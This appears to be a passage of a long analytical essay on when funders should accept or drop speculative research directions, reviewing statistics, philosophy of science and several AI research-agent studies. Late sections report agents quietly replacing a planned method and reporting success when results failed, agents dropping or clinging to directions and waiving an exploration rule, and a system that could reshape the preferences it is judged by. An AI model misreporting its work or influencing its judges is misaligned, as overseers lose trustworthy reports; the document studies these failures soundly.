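Ten caching studies that share a faulty dataset may all fail because of it, in which case the funder learns about the dataset but not about the ten ideas. Detours that rely on the same earlier work are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters. If detours come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two detours in the same group, the number required rises by a factor of

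1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the funder needs about 219 detours instead of 59. If the detours in a group always succeed or fail together, the factor is 10 and each group counts as one detour. The correction is only approximate because statisticians designed it for the precision of averages, not the chance of having no successes. Under the beta-binomial, a common model of correlated outcomes, the number is 140 instead of 219. With either method, the funder needs at least twice as many detours as in the simple calculation.

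AI research projects could be heavily dependent on one another. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which about 95 per cent of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. The remaining 200 or so are enough to test a claimed rate of 5 per cent but far too few to test one of 0.1 per cent. In their own system, a human gave the labs a single broad direction, to improve the early training of language models. The labs' work converged on one technique, building a large model from a smaller trained one, so twenty projects on it would count as closer to one independent trial than to twenty.

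Successes also cluster. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* notes that duplicate successes should be expected when scientists of similar ability pursue projects with highly correlated risks. Ten successes from one family of caching studies may therefore reflect a single good idea, and they are weak evidence that the system's other detours are worthwhile.

A defender might offer a new excuse, that the 219 failures were not independent because they all had a common cause. The defender should then name the cause, so that the system can repeat a few of the detours without it. The excuse also weakens the case for tolerating many detours, which is partly that they spread the risk. If 219 detours can fail for one reason, they spread it very little.

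A critic who counts unfinished detours as failures condemns the agenda too early, but if they are treated as pending, a defender can postpone the verdict forever by starting new ones. The simplest solution, as in lineage accounting, is to leave out all unfinished detours.

The funder can also give younger detours partial weight, based on the share of successes expected by their age. Suppose the horizon is 12 months and the delays before success are exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 months. About half the successes that arrive within the horizon should then arrive in the first three months. The long-tailed pattern used earlier, S(t) = 5/(5 + t), gives almost the same fraction. A three-month-old detour without a success therefore counts as about half a mature failure, and 40 mature failures plus 38 of these are about as informative as 59 mature failures. Because the weights depend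 on the assumed delays, the funder should choose them before looking at the outcomes.

### One success that pays for all the failures

An agenda can succeed with a low conversion rate. Suppose each of 2,995 detours costs 2 and one of them produces a result worth 10,000. The agenda has cost 5,990 and made a profit, although its observed conversion rate is only 0.03 per cent. The funder should therefore compare the total value of the results with the total cost.

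A detour that costs c and yields V if it succeeds breaks even when its chance of success is c/V. To rule out a success rate that high with 95% confidence, the funder needs to see about 3V/c detours fail without a single success. Those detours together cost about 3V, so showing that an agenda is not worth its cost means spending about three times what a success would be worth. The funder can afford this if success would save a few months of computing, but not if the defender promises to save millions of lives. In that case, the funder has to rely on what is already known about similar work.

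*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using prior knowledge whenever an event has not yet occurred. It also warns that upper 95 per cent bounds can mislead people who use them in later decisions. Suppose the funder's earlier experience carries the same weight as seeing one success in ten detours, and the agenda needs a success rate of 5 per cent to break even. After eleven more failures, the funder's estimate falls to one in 21, which is below the break-even rate. Convincing a defender who disputes that earlier experience would take 59 detours without a success, but a funder with good reason for pessimism needn't wait that long.

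A single large success is also weak evidence about future detours. With one success in 2,995 independent detours, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 118,000 to 1 in 540. If a success is worth 10,000, the agenda breaks even at a rate of 1 in 5,000, well inside that range. The success has made up for the detours so far, but it doesn't show whether the next 3,000 are worth running.

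### The division of cognitive labour

A community may have good reason to fund a line of research that everyone agrees is unlikely to succeed. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess and build models. All of them think crystallography has the better chance, so each chooses it. If only model-building can solve the problem, the whole community fails, although no chemist made an unreasonable choice.

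Kitcher asks how a ruler who controlled all N chemists should divide them. Let p₁ be the chance that the better method succeeds with unlimited workers, p₂ the same chance for the worse one, and k a measure of how quickly extra workers help. With n workers, method i succeeds with probability

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn))

Each new worker adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. The ruler does best by moving workers to the worse method until one more would add equally little to either, which leaves the better method with

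n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

The worse method gets the rest, but only if

ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

If the difference between the methods is larger than that, the worse one gets no workers. Suppose there are 100 workers, k is 0.05, and the better method has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding with unlimited workers.

| Chance of the worse method, with unlimited workers | Workers it should get |
|---|---|
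| 5% | 27 |
| 0.5% | 4 |
| 0.3% | 0 |

In the first row, the division raises the community's chance of success from 49.7 to 52.4 per cent. This gain is a reason to tolerate unpromising work, even when everybody agrees on the odds and nobody mistakes a bad method for a good one.

But this argument supports spending only a limited share of the budget on detours. Suppose there are nine unlikely methods alongside the main one, each with a 5 per cent chance. Extending Kitcher's calculation gives each of them five or six workers, about 49 in all, and leaves 51 on the main method. A tenth method with a 3 per cent chance would get no workers, although it would get 22 if it were the only alternative. Every good rival raises the standard that a new detour has to meet, so an AI system that can propose thousands of unlikely directions can't use this argument to excuse all of them.

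Some research needs a critical mass of workers before it makes much progress. Kitcher models this with a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as workers are added. If there are too few workers to realise the full potential of even the better method, they should all work on it. So a funder with little computing time may have no reason to support the unlikely line.

Kitcher's historical examples also involve small minorities. By the 1790s only a handful of chemists, including Joseph Priestley, still defended the phlogiston theory of burning, and in the 1920s and 1930s the geologist Alexander du Toit was one of a few who kept working on continental drift. Kitcher thinks their communities benefited from having them, although only continental drift was later accepted. He doesn't suggest that more chemists should have joined Priestley. When he extends the model from methods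 to theories, he values the outcomes at a later "time of reckoning", so the model includes a time horizon.

No ruler assigns the work in human communities, but Kitcher suggests that ambition may partly distribute it, since a scientist who joins a less crowded method has fewer colleagues to share the prize with. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, similarly explains why the first discoverer gets all the credit. He treats any reward scheme as a way to allocate resources, and argues that this one works well when a second success adds little to the first.

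Ambition doesn't always produce the right division of labour. In the example with a 5 per cent alternative, a lone worker on the worse method would have a 0.24 per cent chance of the prize, against 0.50 per cent for each of the 100 on the better one. Nobody would switch, although the community needs 27 people to. Heesen's *The credit incentive to be a maverick* models scientists who trade off a project's impact, chance of success and speed, and finds that those who maximise credit do not form especially effective communities.

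Designers of AI researchers can set the division of labor directly. Asaria and colleagues give their agents different dispositions: mavericks propose risky work, followers extend directions that already show results, and skeptics try to replicate or refute them. The first two come from simulations like those in Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), where scientists move across a landscape whose points are research approaches and whose height is the significance of the results. Followers alone did worse than scientists who ignored one another, while mavericks alone did far better. Mixing the two also made the followers more productive. Weisberg and Muldoon conclude that a mixture is ideal in many fields.

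Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks explore a single research topic and avoid only the approaches that others have already tried. The landscape also has a fixed height at every point, because Weisberg and Muldoon assume that everyone working on the topic would judge significance in nearly the same way. *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg 2010) gives a related warning that Kitcher's and Strevens's models require every scientist to know what all the others are doing. A funder of open-ended research seldom has such agreement about significance or such complete knowledge of what others are doing.

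### Whose judgement counts?

Any count of payoffs depends on who decides what a payoff is. Suppose 100 independent detours have passed their horizon, and the defender claims a payoff rate of 5 per cent. Three sets of judges could reach very different totals.

| Basis of judgement | Payoffs counted | Chance of so few if the rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| The system's original goals | 0 | 0.6% |
| Judges and criteria chosen before the work began | 2 | 12% |
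| People's present opinions | 6 | 77% |

The agenda has failed by its original goals, but current opinion is that it is doing slightly better than the defender claimed. The judges chosen beforehand have not yet settled the question.

Judging an agenda by its original goals has the advantage that nobody can adjust them afterwards. But by that standard, the vacuum tube's use in computers would be worthless to anyone who had paid for better radio, and a change of direction would be mistaken for failure. Judging by present opinion avoids both problems, but the people consulted may have grown used to the work, or the defender may have picked them because they like it.

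Choosing the judges in advance prevents that kind of selection. The judges needn't hold the agenda strictly to its original goals, because the funder can tell them to accept valuable results that nobody expected. They will still disagree. *Rationally warranted promise (2025)*, a philosophical account of when an idea is worth pursuing, does not rank theoretical virtues such as coherence, because scientists reasonably weigh them differently. A panel should therefore have several members, and the funder should decide beforehand how to combine their votes.

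The same judge may also give a different answer on a different day. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, a median of 23 days apart. Each time, every participant rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a recent paper in their field. The idea from the paper was the same both times, but participants were not told that it would return. They scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and gave it an overall mark out of 10, for a total of 7,938 ratings.

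The average mark for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could easily be chance. Individual marks were less stable, with a reliability of 0.586, where 1 means perfect agreement between the two occasions. A person's mark would have to change by about 4.4 points before an observer could be confident that they had changed their mind. The importance that participants gave to the eight qualities did not change significantly.

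The experimenters also adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first set of ratings and used it to choose the new ideas for the second set. These scored 0.29 points higher. But once they subtracted the change in each participant's score for the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

Despite the paper's title, this is better evidence that expert ratings are noisy than that they drift in one direction. The interval for the corrected gain is wide enough to include a modest real improvement, and the correction relies on one noisy rating per person. Three weeks is also very short compared with the life of an agenda. Participants rated proposals, which are probably harder to judge than finished results.

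A funder can still use the findings. A single rating had a typical error of about 1.6 points. Averaging ten judges would cut that to about 0.5 if their errors were independent. The stable weights suggest that written criteria can last at least a few weeks. Repeating an idea is also useful, because if judges begin to give higher marks to old results as well as new ones, the system has not necessarily improved.

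### A system that changes what people value

A change in readers' interests is a greater danger than a drop in their standards. A system that publishes hundreds of clear, enthusiastic papers on caching might eventually persuade its readers to care about caching. They would then count its old detours as payoffs. The conversion rate would rise and the defender's promise would come true, even though the papers were no more useful than before.

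The system needn't intend any of this. If a funder keeps whichever projects get good ratings, and people come to like some topics through repeated exposure, the funder will end up selecting those topics. In the ratings study, Zhang and colleagues cite research in which exposure to AI-generated material changed people's standards and beliefs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions (2024)* concerns the general problem, in which an AI system can influence the preferences people use to judge it. In research, this could be worse than an ordinary degenerating problem shift, Lakatos's term for a move to less interesting problems, because the people who should notice the shift would have come to find the new problems interesting.

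A funder can't simply forbid research from changing what people want. Hardly anyone in 1900 wanted an electronic computer, and people came to want one partly because they learned what it could do. If hospitals learn from caching papers that they can store scans more cheaply, their new interest in caching is a real payoff. Learning that a result meets an existing need is different from coming to like a subject through constant exposure to it.

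To tell whether regular readers have learned from the system or been biased by it, the funder can keep some judges away from its output. Suppose the regular readers say that six of 100 detours led to useful results, and the unexposed judges say that none did. This doesn't prove that the system has biased its readers, because the judges may not understand the work. Someone other than the system should therefore explain the results to them, including what each is for and what it replaces. If the judges then count five or six, the readers had probably learned something. If they still count none, the funder should not treat the readers' enthusiasm as evidence that the detours were useful.

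## How do current AI research systems decide when to drop a direction?

Few AI research systems have an explicit rule for dropping a direction. Some stop when they miss a target or run out of budget, and some change direction without anyone deciding to, by replacing a hard experiment with an easier one. Most developers of the systems described here worried more about agents giving up too early than carrying on too long.

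### Station's minimum stay

In Station, six AI agents share a research question but have no score to measure their progress. Three run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each agent picks its own direction, requests experiments from a coding assistant and publishes papers in an internal archive that the others can read. A run lasts 300 ticks, and in each tick every agent receives an observation and responds.

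Du and Chung first built Station for tasks with a score, then added two mechanisms for questions without one. The first is a Supervisor, an agent that may no longer run experiments or publish. Every other agent must send it a proposal explaining why a serious human researcher would care about the direction, and must commit to that direction for at least 60 ticks, a fifth of the run. The Supervisor may not suggest topics. Its instructions are to refuse almost every early request to change direction, even after a series of negative results, unless the work has become impossible.

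The second mechanism, Meta Reflection, makes each agent stop every 50 ticks and review its own work as if it were an outside human expert. GPT-5.5 writes all these reviews, because Du and Chung found it more rigorous and neutral than the other models. The system draws each review's topic at random from a list of 11. One topic is pivot speed, which covers both hopping between directions after a few failures and staying with a futile approach while pretending to do research. Another is research taste, where the prompt uses a short version of the stepping-stone defence. It encourages the agent to keep its preferences after failed experiments and cites Geoffrey Hinton's years of work on deep learning before it won wide recognition. An agent stays in Station for at most 150 ticks, enough for about three reviews. If all topics are equally likely, it has roughly a one in four chance of ever drawing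 pivot speed.

The 60 ticks set the earliest time at which an agent may leave, not a deadline for showing a payoff. When the commitment ends, an agent that wants to continue only has to declare an extension in a set form of words, while one that wants to change direction has to write a new proposal and get it approved. Continuing is therefore easier, and it doesn't depend on having found anything. Even when an agent is forced to leave, its direction can continue, because a successor can inherit its name and notes.

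### What the agents rediscovered

Du and Chung measured progress without a score by giving agents the research questions from three papers that a leading machine learning conference had chosen for oral presentation. They withheld the findings, disabled internet access and counted how many of the findings the agents reported with evidence. They ran the same tasks on two other systems, with at least as much experiment time. One was OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates work to others. The other was AI Scientist-v2, which searches a tree of possible experiments under central control, and they tested it with each of three models. Every system had three runs per task.

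| Task | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a game-playing network plans ahead | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Hidden regularities in a language model's outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How a recurrent network remembers and forgets | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

GPT-5.5 graded the reports. One of the planning paper's authors checked six of them without knowing which system had written each, and agreed with the grading on 64 of 66 points. The gaps are large, but the systems differed in more than their rules. Station, for instance, mixed models from three developers, so Du and Chung do not attribute its advantage to its decentralised design. Reports also earned no credit for valuable discoveries that the original researchers missed.

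Du and Chung then removed both new mechanisms and repeated the planning task. Recovery fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent, and the agents did especially badly on findings that required them to build on earlier ones. This is the best evidence in the study that persistence helps, but it comes from three runs on one task. Because Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together, we also can't separate the effect of the commitment from that of the reviews.

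The average project also shortened, from 67.0 to 55.5 ticks. Some of that difference comes from the Supervisor's rule that agents cannot leave before 60 ticks, and a longer project isn't necessarily a better one. After 71.7 per cent of 92 reviews, the agents ran experiments that deepened or checked their existing direction, but many of them could not have left it anyway.

Chung is also a co-author of the planning paper. He and Du fixed the list of findings before any runs began, and every system received the same question and materials, so the overlap doesn't obviously favour Station over its rivals. But Station did best on the planning task, which was also the only one on which they tested the mechanisms. The same test on a paper by researchers unconnected to them would be more convincing.

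The timing of Station's discoveries bears on Feyerabend's question about waiting a little longer. Station had recovered 61.2 per cent of the listed findings by tick 100, and the other 200 ticks added only 1.5 percentage points. Agents work alone for their first 20 ticks, so no 60-tick commitment can end before about tick 80. Station had therefore made most of its listed discoveries by about the time the earliest commitments could end. Later work may have produced good results that were not on the lists, but these runs give little support for renewing a commitment automatically.

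In one of two further tasks that had no original paper to match, the agents studied subliminal learning, in which a language model passes on a preference, such as a liking for cats, through training data that consists only of numbers. They found that the effect first grew and then shrank as the number of adjustable parameters increased, and human researchers independently reported the same pattern. A follow-up study showed that the pattern disappears with properly tuned learning rates and enough data. The agents also found that adjusting only the network's early layers restored the effect where it had failed. Du and Chung confirmed this for five animals and believe it is new. Agents that choose their own directions can evidently produce results that researchers want, but human researchers reporting the same result does not prove that it will hold up.

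### The streetlight effect

In the planning paper, one author also rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author scored 75 per cent of them 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they dwelt on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. Station's rules require a proposal to explain why it would interest human researchers, but they also instruct the Supervisor to approve most first proposals and then enforce them, so a commitment protects a trivial direction as firmly as a good one.

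The ratings do not establish a conversion rate. They come from one person, who had already answered the question in a particular way and was judging plans rather than results. Du and Chung probably also removed some of the best proposals when they left out those that overlapped with the paper. Even if all 24 proposals had failed, an agenda with a true conversion rate of 5 per cent would still see 24 failures in a row 29 per cent of the time.

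Du and Chung explain the poor choices partly by the streetlight effect, named after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. An agent picks a question because it is easy to investigate, then justifies it as important. In the task on recurrent networks, many agents tried to improve memory performance, which gave them a clear number to raise, and paid less attention to why the networks forget. They recovered only 7.4 per cent of the findings about forgetting in the more complex, nonlinear networks.

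The agents may also have avoided the harder questions because they couldn't answer them. On the planning task, they could usually locate the network's internal plans but struggled to manipulate them or explain how they worked. We therefore can't tell from the recovery figures whether the agents preferred easy questions or lacked the skill to answer harder ones.

A funder with no other information may accept that an odd-looking question could turn out to matter, but a funder who knows that the system tends to choose whatever is easiest to measure has much less reason to trust its claim that the question is important. Fujimura's agent, which drew its topics from the limits of its own machine, may have had a similar bias.

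An agent can also redirect a line of research instead of dropping it. One Station agent had built a method for studying how the game-playing network keeps track of walls and corridors, which had little to do with planning. During a review, the agent recognised this and applied the same method to the boxes that the network has to push, where planning does matter.

### Predictions fixed before the run

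*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a research loop for a simulated four-legged robot, with a stricter check on what agents claim afterwards. The robot has to cross a room full of pillars, and the researchers wanted to know which training methods still work when the pillars are closer together. The paper reports that an earlier version of the loop had drifted into small refinements of whatever scored best at the time.

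In the new version, the agents fill in a card for every experiment. Before training starts, they write down why the experiment is worth doing, what they expect to happen and what result would falsify that expectation. Nobody can change these entries once the experiment runs. The agents later add the outcome, their explanation of it and the next open question. In one case, a method improved the score by 2.6 points, but the agents had set the threshold at 3 on its card, so they recorded the hypothesis as falsified. Setting a threshold in advance applies the same discipline to the size of an effect as setting a deadline does to when it should appear.

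Zhang and colleagues ran the loop twice across eleven streams of work, once with a record of a researcher's taste and once without. The agents falsified 20 of 27 hypotheses with the record and 19 of 27 without it. That many failures suggests the agents weren't choosing predictions that were bound to succeed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that structure alone prevents drift, but both arms used the cards. The evidence that a loop drifts without the cards comes from the earlier version, not a controlled comparison.

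A direction does not have to end when a hypothesis is falsified. In the arm without the taste record, the agents tried to make a robot that learned by imitation respond more consistently, and then gave its network more capacity. Both hypotheses failed. The agents traced the problem to the expert program that the robot was imitating, which had never moved sideways in about 8.65 million recorded frames. They rebuilt the demonstrations to include sidestepping and braking, and the robot then reached 90.96 on the study's weighted success score, compared with 78.72 for the starting policy. This was the best result from training in either arm.

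Each card links to the question that led to it, so anyone can trace this lineage through both failures. It is less clear whether the failures were stepping stones. About seven streams independently reached the same diagnosis of the expert program, so the breakthrough probably didn't need those two failures in particular.

The cards also show the risk of drawing too broad a conclusion from one failure. In the same arm, an experiment that combined the new demonstrations with a design that first predicts a path and then follows it scored 8.06. The agents closed that line after a single run, since the rules did not require them to repeat clear failures. The score was low because the path-following program couldn't move the robot sideways. But the other arm improved the same path-based starting policy from 63.39 to 78.48, mostly by retuning that program. Anyone who had rejected path prediction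 in general because of the first result would have missed this improvement.

The cards test hypotheses, not whether the question matters. An agent could predict on a card that a new cache will cut reading time by at least 3 per cent, and record the result honestly, even if nobody wanted a faster cache. The motivation entry links the experiment to an earlier finding or open question, but that may be equally obscure, and the falsification clause doesn't apply to the motivation entry. Researchers could make the promise of a payoff falsifiable by adding a prediction to the card, such as "someone outside this project will use the result within a year".

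### A record of one researcher's taste

In the first arm of an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents consulted a program called kkanbu about what mattered whenever they had to choose what to read, test or investigate next. In the second arm, they made these choices from the shared project description. Kkanbu stores one researcher's views on what makes research worthwhile. It holds 54 short statements, mostly from interviews, along with the reasons for them and the links between them. One is that a score without an explanation of the mechanism is not a real result.

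The taste record did not clearly raise the scores. The best trained policy in the arm with the taste record scored 88.48, below the other arm's 90.96. The taste-record arm did produce the highest score overall, 92.43, by adding a safety filter to an already trained policy, but the researchers picked the filter's setting from five options using the same conditions on which they reported the score.

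Kkanbu changed which directions the agents explored. Five experiments with kkanbu adapted a policy after training, which none of the 34 experiments without it attempted. The agents also made better use of failures. Without kkanbu, they tried one idea about rewarding braking in four experiments across three streams, because the streams had no access to each other's negative results. With it, they used a failure from one stream in designing another within a day. A system that doesn't share failures between streams may have to drop the same direction several times.

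Zhang and colleagues report that kkanbu's attempts at new approaches led to the failures that used the most resources, and that its hypotheses succeeded no more often than those in the other arm. A different researcher ran each arm, so the researchers' own habits may explain some of the differences. The project description also already contained much of the taste that kkanbu was meant to supply.

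The program resembles Stanley and Lehman's advice to follow interestingness, except that the researchers fixed the criteria for judging it before the run. The criteria therefore could not shift to favor whatever the system produced, as a human reader's taste might. They also could not be corrected during the run if the researcher whose taste they described was wrong. An agenda can fit one researcher's taste perfectly and still lead to nothing that other people value.

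### Giving up too early, then not at all

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that both mistakes can occur in one project. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

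The agents began with ambitious ideas that the authors thought reasonable, then discarded them after small and unconvincing tests. One agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then argued that no method of the kind could work, which one of the human authors called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The other agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

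Both agents chose a weak direction and stayed with it. An AI reviewer read the drafts in fifteen rounds of revision and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they could have started again with a fresh agent that knew nothing of the failed approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of money does not explain why they kept going.

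Kirgis and colleagues tried to prevent hasty choices by forbidding the agents to start writing during the first 48 hours. But they let another AI agent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, and exploration still ended early. A minimum exploration period is of little use if the system can waive it. The agents also lost track of other instructions as the days passed, including limits on the paper's length.

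These are only two projects, and the design may have encouraged the agents to persist, since they had to produce a paper and had no option to report failure. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers. The AI reviewer may also have rejected everything it read, in which case the agents were less wrong to ignore it. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new run showed many of the same faults but used up its model budget in just over two days. They plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5.

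A system can also abandon a direction while still claiming to follow it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a research idea through to a finished paper, three of which failed. In one, the plan was to combine a learned model of an environment with tree-search planning. The training runs kept hitting time limits, and the coding agent replaced the method with a simpler, familiar one, although nobody had decided to give up the original idea. The agents also tended to report success when the results had plainly failed, and in one case they went on to test a hypothesis even though the baseline performed 95 per cent below published benchmarks.

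Trehan and Chopra included an agent to decide, after a failure, whether to revise the idea, revise the hypotheses or ask for advice. It rarely ran, because people ended most of the failed experiments themselves. Their study therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI system can make that decision well.

One approach is to take the decision to stop away from the agent that did the work. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that wrote their reports after a single shallow pass. Asking them to draw on ideas from other fields changed their starting points, but they still stopped just as early. An external loop worked better. In one run, it rejected work that looked finished and made the agent try combinations it had skipped, then accepted a cautious result that kept the original baseline. The extra search brought no improvement, but it gave a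 better reason for stopping.

### Targets and plateaus

*AutoResearch* (2026), a paper from EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab, describes a system that explicitly chooses whether to continue, revise, scale up or stop. Its developers tested these decisions on three tasks from Kaggle, a data science competition website, and set a target for each task beforehand.

| Task and measure | Start | Best result | Target | Decision |
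|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survivors, accuracy | 0.822 | 0.843 | 0.830 | Scale up |
| House prices, error (lower is better) | 0.2008 | 0.1251 | 0.120 | Revise |
| Tweets about disasters, F1 score | 0.763 | 0.805 | 0.835 | Stop |

The system had closed about 94 per cent of the gap to its target on house prices. On the tweets, it had closed 58 per cent and its latest changes brought only marginal gains, so it stopped and kept a record of the negative result. This resembles Peirce's rule of leaving a study when further effort would achieve more elsewhere, except that the system compared its progress with a target rather than with other uses of the computing time.

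The decisions look sensible, but each task came with a score that rose or fell after every change. A detour that raised the score only late would look like a plateau until then. The scores also measure success at a task, not the task's importance. For example, the system decided to scale up its work on the Titanic task, a well-known practice exercise, although nobody needs the answer.

*AutoResearch* also reports how many ideas did not advance, which lineage accounting requires and many studies omit. In one week, the system generated about 2,584 candidate ideas. Reviews by several AI models reduced these to about 355, of which the system tested roughly 22. It validated about 14, which is 64 per cent of the ideas tested and 0.5 per cent of those generated. Neither percentage is a conversion rate, because "validated" means that an experiment supported the idea, not that anyone valued it. Most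 of the 355 were still waiting for an experiment, so the system's choice of which to test first probably mattered more than its decisions to stop.

### Horizon, lineage and expected value in practice

None of these systems uses all three of the methods that could limit the stepping-stone defence.

| System | Horizon | Lineage | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station | Minimum stay only | Papers can cite earlier ones, but no count of payoffs | No |
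| Quadruped loop | None; a fixed bar for each result | Cards link each experiment to an earlier question | No, though costly repeats depend on a first trial |
| AutoResearch | None; a target and a judgement that progress has stalled | Keeps evidence and decisions | No, though a first experiment decides on further investment |
| Agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues | Six days for the whole project | Logs only | No |

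The first trials in the quadruped loop and AutoResearch serve as pilot studies, but neither system estimates the value of a success or compares it with the resources required. The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes closer because it estimates how well a family of coding agents will do within a budget, but that estimate depends on a benchmark.

None of these systems has shown that it can recognise when its whole agenda is off course. Station makes the most direct attempt, with a review topic in which the model must assess whether an agent has produced anything of genuine scientific value to society. But the review covers one agent at a time, and its result is only advisory. If all six agents drifted towards trivial questions, the Supervisor would have no authority to redirect them, because its instructions forbid it to choose topics. AutoResearch can stop one direction after another without ever examining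 why its idea generator keeps proposing poor ones. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues received repeated negative verdicts on their entire project but carried on.

People also supplied the overall question or field in all these studies, which gave each system an external standard. A system like Fujimura's, which chooses its own question, lacks even that standard. People made the broader judgements too, including the author who rated Station's proposals and the researchers who ended Trehan and Chopra's failed experiments. Du and Chung have published their agents' full dialogues, and Zhang and colleagues have published the complete experiment records from both arms, so independent researchers could begin to judge more systematically by counting which detours led to something.
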